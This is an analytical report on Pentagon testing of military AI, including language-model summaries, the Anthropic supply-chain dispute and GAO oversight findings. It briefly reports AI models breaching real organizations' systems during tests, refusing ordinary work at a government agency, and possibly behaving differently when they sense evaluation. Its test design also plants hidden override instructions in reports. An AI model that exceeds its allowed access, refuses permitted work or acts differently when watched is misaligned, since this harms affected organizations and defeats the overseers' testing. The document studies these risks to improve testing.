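If two candidate words score 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring word about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At zero it should always pick that word. In practice, answers can still vary at zero because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping slightly changes the rounding. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked one model the same question 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different answers.

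This variation matters when several people rely on the same information. Suppose a model includes an important warning in its summary nine times out of ten. If ten analysts each ask for a summary of the same reports, the chance that all ten see the warning is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

The supplier may also change the model, although such a change is more noticeable on military networks than in a public chatbot. The most detailed public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to evidence the Department did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Department's systems. To change it, the company has to train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement.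 Cloud providers and the Department then test the replacement before approving it for operations, comparing its answers to realistic prompts with those given by earlier models and by people. Other suppliers may have different arrangements.

For testers, replacing a general-purpose model is more like buying a different detector than retraining the same one, because the new model may differ in its training data, its size and the requests it refuses.

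### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

In December 2025, the Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said 80,000 of the Department's personnel were using commercial AI tools that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. The June figure is about 43 percent of the Department's workforce. Both usage figures come from the Department, and it isn't clear how often a person has to use a tool to count as a user.

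GAO found that the Department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. GAO describes a use case as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. An inventory of that size can't record what 1.5 million people ask a chatbot to do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who said, "I'll use it for anything I can," and who now turns away staff whose work hasn't been through AI at least once. Managers may well have good reasons to encourage experiments, but an instruction to use AI on everything is close to the opposite of a defined use.

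Officials have described some of the tasks. Michael described loading papers into a model and getting a draft of a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, and another official said that a report written with GenAI.mil was his team's best in five years. The time saved is a benefit, but neither man gave an error rate, and a fluent report could impress readers even if it contained a wrong number.

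The most serious known use is in the Maven Smart System, a command platform from the software company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Central Command used Claude through this platform to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. It also cites Pentagon data that count 13,000 strikes over 38 days of the campaign. These figures don't measure how much Claude contributed to any particular target or how many of its suggestions people rejected.

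The pace affects what human review can accomplish. If 20 people had worked on those 1,000 targets for 24 hours, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. That may be plenty for a known radar site but far too little for a building whose occupants might have moved. A defined use for this task would have to include the time a reviewer needs, and testers would have to try the system at that pace.

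In September 2026 Michael told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", along with about 90 percent of the Department's classified AI work. Staff on Maven now use OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and he said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Neither speed nor popularity shows that the new models make fewer mistakes about targets. Michael makes a stronger argument that the military should have several models because depending on one supplier would leave it stuck if that supplier fell behind. But each model needs its own tests for each use. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of suppliers authorized for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1, without a matching increase in the Department's capacity to evaluate them.

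### Test guidance for generative AI

In Manual 5000.101, its manual for operational testers, the Department of Defense excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" and promises an update once test procedures for them mature. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other content, so the exclusion covers every model on GenAI.mil. It also covers systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as the winner of the 2020 simulated dogfight.

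No update that closes this gap appears to be public. The "reliable" principle, which covers all AI capabilities, and the Department's general policy on operational testing still apply to the excluded models. But testers have no binding, AI-specific steps for these models, which are probably the ones people in the Department use most. Maven is an awkward case because the manual covers its image detectors but not a language model that ranks what they find.

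The exclusion was defensible in December 2024, because unvalidated methods would have given false confidence and the manual openly acknowledged the gap. The exclusion has become harder to defend as the number of users has grown, since "until procedures mature" has no deadline.

Other guidance partly covers general-purpose models. In December 2024, the Chief Digital and AI Office released a generative AI toolkit that helps project teams identify risks and choose safeguards. The toolkit can prompt a team to ask whether a model invents facts, but it has no binding standard for testing this.

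Congress went further in Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Department to set up a cross-functional team on AI model assessment by June 2026 and to have a standard assessment framework by June 2027. If the team meets the 2027 deadline, the framework will arrive about 18 months after GenAI.mil opened. The White House's June 2026 memorandum called for standardized test methods by October 3 of that year, but none appear to be public either. Kane and Chaudhry add that the memorandum made assurance a priority without naming an office to carry it out or directing money to it.

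### Three ways to apply the principle

The Department could approve each application of a model, approve the model for a class of tasks, or allow everything except a list of forbidden uses.

| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each application | Summarizing one command's reports for its trained analysts | Test results match the use | Too slow for casual tasks |
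| Approve a class of tasks | Summarizing any English document of up to 20 pages | One test serves many users | An average can hide a weak task |
| Forbid listed uses | Anything except directing autonomous weapons | Quick, and easy to explain | No evidence about the uses it allows |

Approving each application fits the wording of the principle best. An application here includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, and the people who check its work, so testers can treat it much like the truck detector. But testing every application could take a lot of work. Suppose the Department has 500 applications, each needs 300 test cases, and a person takes half an hour to score a case. Scoring would take 75,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work, for one version of one model. Automated scoring would reduce this work, but someone would have to test the scorer.

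Defining the use as a class of tasks is more practical for ordinary office work, but good results on many maintenance logs can hide poor ones on a few intelligence reports. The office would have to test samples of each kind of document separately and exclude from the defined use any kind the model handles badly.

Suppliers' contracts often list forbidden uses. OpenAI says its contracts with the Department prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a list can prevent the worst misuse before any testing, but it can also be too vague to settle important cases. For example, ranking targets for a commander might or might not count as a high-stakes automated decision, depending on how closely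 the commander reads the ranking.

Enforcing a list is difficult too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. The Department could monitor use through logs if it chose to.

A forbidden list alone doesn't satisfy a strict reading of the principle, because it leaves the permitted uses undefined and untested. The three approaches work better together. An office could approve a class of low-risk tasks such as editing memos, require separate approval for anything that contributes to an intelligence report or a strike, and forbid a few uses outright. It is hard to notice when a task moves from one group to another. For example, a memo about ammunition stocks may start as office work, but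 it becomes part of a strike decision if a planner uses it to choose a target.

### Testing summaries of intelligence reports

"Help analysts with reports" is as vague as "help analysts find enemy vehicles". A hypothetical office could turn it into this defined use:

| Part of the use | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarize up to 20 reports on one subject in one page, with a source for every sentence |
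| Users | Trained analysts who check each sentence against its source |
| Inputs | English text reports of up to ten pages each |
| Fixed settings | One model version, one set of instructions, one temperature |
| Prohibited | Translating, recommending targets, adding facts from outside the reports, or sending a summary out unchecked |

The ban on outside facts makes testing much easier, because scorers only have to check whether the 20 reports support each sentence. They can't judge whether most claims about a foreign army are true.

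They would next collect sets of past reports. Classified reports have an advantage over public test questions because they are unlikely to be in a commercial model's training data unless a supplier adapted the model on them. A random sample would show ordinary performance. Testers should also add difficult sets, such as reports that contradict each other, a report that its authors later withdrew, and three reports that all repeat one informant. A careless summary would present that informant as three independent sources. Some reports should contain hidden instructions to ignore the other documents, since an enemy who expects an AI to read a captured file might plant them.

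Words of probability need special attention. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent. A summary that changes "an attack is likely" to "an attack is very likely" or "an attack will happen" can mislead a commander even if every name and date is right.

Scorers would list the key facts in each set before seeing any summary, then mark each sentence as supported, distorted or unsupported. They will sometimes disagree. Suppose two scorers each mark 10 percent of sentences as faulty and agree on 90 percent of all sentences. That sounds good, but two people marking sentences at random at those rates would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

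κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0.44 is only moderate. The office would need clearer scoring rules before it could trust an error rate.

The failure criteria should be written down before the trial. Here, a critical error means an invented fact, a reversed meaning, an omitted warning or overstated confidence.

| Measure | The use fails if |
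|---|---|
| Critical errors after the analyst's check | More than one in 473 summaries |
| Missing facts | More than 5% of those the scorers listed |
| Refusals | The model declines more than 1% of proper requests |
| Hidden instructions | The model follows any of them |
| Time | Checking takes longer than writing the summary unaided |

The first limit uses the same arithmetic as the truck test, in which one failure in 473 trials rules out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. A process with one critical error per 1,000 summaries would pass about 92 percent of the time, but one with a critical error per 200 would pass only about 32 percent of the time, even though its true rate is below the limit.

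If just 1 percent of sentences contain a mistake, about 14 percent of 15-sentence summaries will contain at least one. The accuracy of finished summaries therefore depends heavily on how well analysts catch mistakes. Testers could plant one critical error in each of 40 summaries and count how many the analysts catch. If the analysts catch 34, or 85 percent, and the model makes a critical error in 4 percent of summaries, about 0.6 percent of finished summaries would still have one. With only 40 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 70 percent, which would leave 1.2 percent. People also tend to look harder when they know that a trial contains planted errors.

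Having the model summarize the same set of reports several times shows how much its answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing on new sets. Five summaries of each of 60 sets make 300 summaries. If errors on the same set have a correlation of 0.5, those 300 carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. Testers who want both repeated runs and broad coverage could summarize all 473 sets once, then repeat 30 of the hardest ones ten times each.

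They should also score summaries that analysts wrote without a model, mixed in with the others so the scorers can't tell which is which. If unaided analysts make a critical error in 2 percent of summaries and the model-assisted process makes one in 1.5 percent, rejecting that process would leave the commander worse off. The office might then reasonably revise its limit, but it should do so openly and before the next trial.

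Approval would cover only this version with these instructions. A new model, a longer limit on reports or a new type of source would require a retest. The 473 sets can be reused for that, provided the supplier never sees them.

### Benchmarks, wording, agents and recognized tests

An office short of time may prefer to rely on a benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare models. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. For questions about made-up things, the rate reached 94 percent. These rates don't predict how often a model would err in the summary task, because models answer HalluLens questions from memory, while the analyst's model is given the reports. The benchmark also dates from April 2025, and the Department now uses newer models. Likewise, a high score on such a benchmark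 would be a weak reason to approve the model for summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested something closer to the task, comparing 4,900 summaries written by ten language models with the original scientific papers. They found that many models stated the conclusions more broadly than the evidence supported. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralize. Intelligence judgments differ from medical findings, but a summary that overgeneralizes either one drops a limit the author included deliberately.

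Wording also mattered in their study. The models overgeneralized about twice as often when told to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. An office could easily add such an instruction as a safeguard without retesting the model. In a more extreme case, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and moved one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model came out in 2023, so nobody should expect swings that large today. Testers should still have ordinary users write some of the requests, because a developer who has spent weeks improving one prompt will get better results than a tired analyst typing a new one. A commander would learn more from the worst result among 20 plausible wordings than from the best.

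Wording matters less if the office fixes the instructions, but agents reintroduce the problem. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching files and running programs, with each step depending on what came before. If every step succeeds 99 percent of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, a 50-step task succeeds with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

To reach 95 percent, each step could fail only about once in 1,000 tries. This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes, and too optimistic when one early error, such as opening the wrong file, spoils everything after it. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks, because tests of single steps can't show which case applies.

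Testers also have to run each test repeatedly. In a 2024 test called τ-bench, Yao and colleagues had agents handle simulated customer-service requests for a shop. An agent using GPT-4o completed about 60 percent of tasks on a single try, but it succeeded in all eight tries on fewer than 25 percent. Newer models do much better on such tests, but the difference between usually working and working every time still matters to a unit that will repeat the same task every day.

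The Department is starting to use agents. GAO found them among the use cases it examined, and a photograph with Vincent's article shows a GenAI.mil team training sailors to build them in July 2026. An official quoted in the same article complained that they could not build any on the platform, so access probably varies. Agents can also do harm during testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

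Unlike the truck detector, some models can detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. Tests are often recognizable because the situation is too neat or the data look invented.

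Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, without substantial further experiments. The good behavior Apollo saw was therefore weaker evidence of alignment, though the finding doesn't show that the model behaved worse outside tests.

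The obvious risk is that a model produces more careful summaries in a trial than in ordinary use. Using real past reports in their normal format and removing signs of a test, such as numbered questions, would help. The office could also score a random sample of ordinary summaries after fielding the model. If the trial found critical errors in 1 percent of summaries and the true rate in use were 3 percent, a sample of about 240 would have an 80 percent chance of revealing the difference. This check works whatever causes the difference, including a change in the reports or careless users.

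### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar language. The California court found that Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

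Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for defense but argued that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said the Department had turned down Anthropic's offer to work together on improving reliability. In an earlier email, he based the limits on what the company knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

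The Department mostly addressed the separate question of who gets to decide. According to the court's account of a February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. ASIS International quoted a statement that the Department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. On the technical side, SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

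Both positions have some force. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, but its contract terms aren't test results, and Amodei's statement gave no failure rate. The Department is responsible for military decisions and already has a review process for autonomous weapons. But it hasn't published evidence that a language model could pass that review, and its testing manual excludes such models because the procedures aren't ready. On the public evidence, Amodei's claim is unproven but more plausible than its opposite. For a weapon that must almost never strike a civilian, the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims the model is good enough.

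The question may also have been hypothetical. The Department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading model within autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

"Any lawful use" can't serve as a defined use under the "reliable" principle, because a task can be legal and still be far beyond the model's abilities. The Department would still have to define narrower uses and test the model for each one.

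When Anthropic refused, the Department designated it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of certain contracts. The Department made its own reliability argument, that Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation and get people killed. The evidence was thin. It included refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the California court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. The Department also relied on a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection. Refusals are a reasonable concern and one of the easier failures to measure, since testers can send a few thousand realistic requests and count how many the model refuses.

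The courts have split over the designation. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that the Department had acted illegally under one law and retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law on September 25. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court thought the fear of a refusal during operations was reasonable and that the law required no hostile intent.

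The appeals court also found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every supplier of a language model has that influence, so the ruling gives a reason to test each new version of any model, whoever makes it.

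On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court's record makes a rehearing likely. For now, the appeals court's ruling lets the Department keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the broader designation (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

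The two sides still describe the forbidden uses differently. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. The court record describes only the two remaining restrictions. Michael may have meant earlier or commercial terms, but outsiders can't check which uses the Department lost because the current contract language isn't public.

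## How far the Pentagon carries out the testing it promises

The Defense Department publishes very little about how it tests its AI. The best independent evidence comes from the GAO review of October 14, 2026. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department and asked each about one AI use case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the five armed services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), the cyber and special operations commands, and three agencies (for military intelligence, for satellite imagery and mapping, and for countering weapons of mass destruction).

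The ten cases are less than 3 percent of the 378 that the Department had reported by February 2026. Officials thought the actual total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

### The survey answers

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some; four had not |
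| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three didn't know |
| Requirements | Four reported a lack of alignment with the Responsible AI tenets |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

Press accounts differ on what officials said about their projects' requirements. KJZZ reports that four officials said their projects' requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes reports that in four cases *no* requirements matched the tenets. For example, a truck detector with nine requirements that matched the tenets and one that didn't might fit the first description but not the second.

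Under either wording, the answer matters for testing, because a detector can't fail a test by missing trucks in snow if no requirement covers snow. But the four systems may still have been tested, since testers can measure things that the requirements omit.

The answers on risk are also easy to misread. A team that has identified a risk may have tested its system more thoroughly than a team that hasn't. The four teams that had identified no risks may have looked carefully and found none, or may not have looked for any.

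A "don't know" answer about monitoring is worrying for a system close to fielding, because the equipment to record its outputs has to be in place before a unit starts using it. It is less worrying for a project years from fielding, and GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ that some of the projects were in early stages.

Most respondents had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the six tenets, one of which covers testing. An initial step could be a draft test plan, so this is weak evidence of how much testing they had done.

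### Limits of ten self-reports

GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't show how common its findings are across the Department. In a random sample of ten projects, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects giving that answer. The ten cases were instead one selected project from each component, so even that wide range doesn't strictly apply.

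The respondents were also describing their own projects to a congressional auditor. They had little reason to make their work look worse than it was, so their admissions of gaps are probably more reliable than their favorable answers. Seven officials said that monitoring would happen, but an auditor would need logs from a fielded system to check whether it did.

None of the answers measures how well a system works. A project could satisfy all six tenets on paper and still produce a system that misses most of the trucks in a winter forest, while a badly documented system could work well.

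Another limit of the review is that its survey predates the January 2026 strategy that put speed first. According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, although the case summaries include information up to March 2026. The officials' answers can serve as a baseline for a later survey, but they can't show whether the strategy has changed how projects test.

### Unfinished plans and empty posts

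GAO also examined the offices that are supposed to help projects follow the guidance. By April 2026, nearly four years after the Department published its implementation plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort (45 percent) were incomplete. All tasks count equally in that percentage, but having components name officials to lead Responsible AI, one of the first tasks the Department finished, is much easier than building tools to test AI.

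In 2023 the Department authorized ten positions for Responsible AI within the Chief Digital and AI Office, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

Officials told GAO that these three people's division was tasked with speeding adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". The 378 reported use cases amount to 126 for each person, although the Department's components carry out most of the AI testing work.

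The working council through which components share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit. Four components said collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter requiring it to continue.

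Two of the survey responses that Bot Mutiny describes relate more directly to testing. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. If those tools include the Responsible AI Toolkit, testers of classified systems can't open it where they work, even though it contains the details of a duty that binds them. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Testers need that transparency to check for leakage.

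The Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing gap. A GAO representative told NPR, in the report that KJZZ published, that the Department had carried out neither recommendation as of October 22. Eight days is too little time to conclude much from that.

A 2023 National Academies study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and no senior official with enough authority over the subject. It recommended putting a general or a civilian of similar rank in charge. The study covered only one service, but it shows that the Department's shortage of expertise and lack of clear responsibility for AI testing predate the staff cuts of 2025.

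### Cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The office had 94 staff, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (2025), so the order cut it by about half. Hegseth also ended much of its contractor support and replaced its leader.

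In his memorandum, Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had identified work that was redundant, nonessential or not required by statute. He argued that this work made it harder to get good systems to troops quickly. The Department expected to save more than $300 million a year, or over $6 million for each of the 48 positions removed, so most of the saving would have to come from something other than salaries.

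The military services' own operational test agencies run most of the trials. The Pentagon's test office approves test plans for the programs it oversees and reports independently to the secretary and Congress. If that office does less, the truck detector could still complete all its test flights, but fewer people outside the service buying it would check whether the flights resembled combat.

In recent years the office has overseen more than 200 programs. If it still oversaw 200, the number per staff member would rise from about two to more than four. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the remaining staff might be too few to oversee critical programs adequately.

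No public evidence appears to link the cuts to a particular fault in an AI system, and such a link would be hard to find. A weakness that testers missed may not appear until a unit meets the conditions that trigger it, and investigators would then have to show that a larger staff would have caught it. A delay in guidance would be easier to see. The office that wrote Manual 5000.101, which still excludes generative AI, now has fewer people to write the promised update. But the manual already excluded generative AI before the cuts, so they can't explain all of the delay.

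### Testing under the January 2026 strategy

In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly seven "pace-setting projects" deploy AI and complete their operational cycles, and report the results to the deputy secretary every month. The projects include GenAI.mil and a network of AI agents for managing battles. The office must also rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.

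Future funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. A sensible measure of impact could include errors, but the memorandum doesn't require an error rate. If one program spends two months testing a truck detector in snow while another fields its detector immediately, the second will look better on speed and probably on usage, and the monthly report may not show the difference in missed trucks.

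The strategy also requires the Department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Testing a model in that time is feasible for one narrow use. Scoring 473 summaries of intelligence reports at half an hour each would take about 237 hours, so six people could finish in a week. But 500 applications would need 75,000 hours of scoring for each new model, and finishing that in a month would require about 470 people working 160 hours each.

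The strategy's passage on "blockers" is ambiguous about testing. It calls for eliminating blockers to activities including data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Just as a blocker to data sharing gets in the way of sharing data, a blocker to testing could be something that gets in the way of testing, such as a six-month wait for a range. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the inhibiting policies.

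Hegseth's speech three days later is ambiguous in the same way. In the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he lists test and evaluation among the areas where the Department now treats barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Officials could read this as an instruction to find more test ranges, which would help the "reliable" principle, or as permission to skip the winter flights, which would undermine it.

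The under secretary for research and engineering oversees a new Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The same official oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office and the Department's policy on developmental testing. This could speed up sensible changes, since one official can fix both a rule and the process behind it, but it also lets the official responsible for meeting deadlines relax some of the checks that might cause delays.

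The strategy still calls for testing, through constant experiments in the field, better simulation, and new ways of fighting that elite units try out with technology companies. But in it the Department of War accepts that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy estimates neither risk and makes no exception for weapons.

In the speech, Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". This definition covers part of what the 2020 principles require but omits defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. Nine months later, GAO still described the five principles as the basis of Responsible AI, so the speech doesn't seem to have replaced them. A program manager could reasonably be unsure which statement to follow.

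It is hard to tell how well the strategy is meeting its own goals. The pace-setting projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 2026, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Department had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. In a September letter quoted by Military Times, three Democratic senators expressed "growing concern" that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

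### What the law requires and what officials can waive

The board's power leaves the statutory requirements alone, but those cover much less than the "reliable" principle does:

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major weapon programs before full-rate production | Title 10, section 4171 | No |
| Live fire testing of covered vehicles, weapons and munitions | Title 10, section 4172 | No, though the law has its own waiver procedure |
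| A standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 | Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act | No |
| Testing every AI capability within its defined uses | Secretary's memorandum, 2020 | Apparently yes |
| Independent test sets and triggers for retesting | Manual 5000.101 | Yes, unless a statute separately requires the same thing |
| Extra testing and senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear |

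Under section 4171, the operational test director must approve a covered program's operational test plan. The director then reports to the secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results show that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The law doesn't set a passing score, and the Department may go ahead with production after a bad report. But Congress would know about the problem and could withhold money.

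This protection applies to major weapon systems, so it wouldn't normally cover a small software project such as the analysts' truck detector or a chatbot for office work. In 2019 Congress created a faster route for buying software, which lets developers update a program every few weeks. Programs using this route generally don't count as major defense acquisition programs, so the law's main operational testing requirement usually doesn't apply to them. Hegseth made it the preferred route for software in March 2025.

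For most AI software, the duty to test therefore comes from the Department's own policies. Program offices still have good reasons to test their systems, but an official who wants to field the truck detector before its winter flights may need only a waiver from within the Department. The Department doesn't appear to have published a list of the requirements the board has waived, so outsiders can't tell how often it has relaxed AI testing.

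Autonomous weapons are a harder case. The urgent-need waiver in Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the directive's testing section, but the directive isn't a statute, so the board's general authority might still apply to that section. A lawyer could argue that the directive's more specific rule should prevail. Congress has separately required the Department to notify it of changes to the directive, which gives lawmakers a chance to object but doesn't require the Department to keep any particular test.

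Presidential orders fall between the two groups. The June 2026 White House memorandum says that measures including testing, evaluation, validation and verification "shall be implemented" for national security AI. An under secretary's board presumably can't waive a presidential instruction, even though such an instruction isn't a statute. But the memorandum doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so a brief trial might satisfy it.

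The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had set minimum practices for high-impact uses, including realistic testing and continued monitoring. The White House ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. It also asked for plans for a national security AI test range if Congress provides the money. Such a range could make testing faster without making it less thorough.

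### The argument for speed

Delaying a useful system can lead to deaths. In 2007 the Department ordered thousands of mine-resistant trucks for Iraq before testing was finished, because roadside bombs were killing soldiers in more lightly protected vehicles. Waiting for full trials would have kept troops in those vehicles longer. A truck detector could present a similar choice. If it can warn units of ambushes that tired analysts would miss, each month of testing leaves units exposed to those ambushes, and that harm won't appear in any test report.

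Field use can also produce evidence that a test range can't. Testers can imitate jamming and camouflage, but they have to guess what an enemy will do. A few weeks of use in Ukraine revealed problems with Project Maven's algorithms that desert imagery had not, and the new images made retraining possible. On this view, giving a system to one unit early is a better test than another year of trials, as long as the developers can update it quickly.

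Testing on the old schedule may also take longer than a version of the software stays in use. If a test takes nine months and a supplier releases a new model every three months, the final report will cover a model three versions old. A commander would then lack equally thorough evidence about the current version.

GAO's December 2025 review of weapon testing supports part of this argument. GAO found that the Department's testing policies didn't fully reflect leading companies' practices, such as involving testers early, testing in short cycles and using digital models of a product throughout its development. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the current approach, also call many of the barriers the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal".

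These points make a strong case for shorter tests, but they don't always justify less testing. Twelve test flights take 12 days with one drone and crew or three days with four drones and crews, and most of the evidence is the same. Testing faster in this way requires more people and equipment at once, which is hard to reconcile with halving the operational test office and leaving seven of ten Responsible AI positions empty.

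The mine-resistant trucks also show the risk to a unit of generalizing from one war. They suited many of Iraq's roads, but they were heavy and struggled on rough ground in Afghanistan, and the Department bought a lighter model in 2009. Rushing the trucks to Iraq may still have been the right decision, but their use there wasn't good evidence of how they would perform on Afghan mountain tracks.

### Failures in the field

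Field evidence is most useful when people can see the failures. A driver knows when a truck gets stuck, but an analyst usually doesn't know when a detector misses one. Suppose 1,000 enemy trucks pass under a unit's drones and the detector misses 100. If patrols later discover ten of those, the unit knows of 900 detections and ten misses, which gives an apparent miss rate of

10 / (900 + 10) = 1.1%

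The true rate is 10 percent. A monthly report based on the unit's experience could therefore show excellent performance, and more months of such reports wouldn't correct the error. Only a deliberate test, such as a search of randomly chosen video, would reveal the missed trucks.

Other failures are visible but deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. The task force also criticized procedures that were largely automatic and training that taught operators to trust the software. The Patriot didn't use modern machine learning, but a targeting system built on a language model could also leave its operators relying on software that misidentifies targets.

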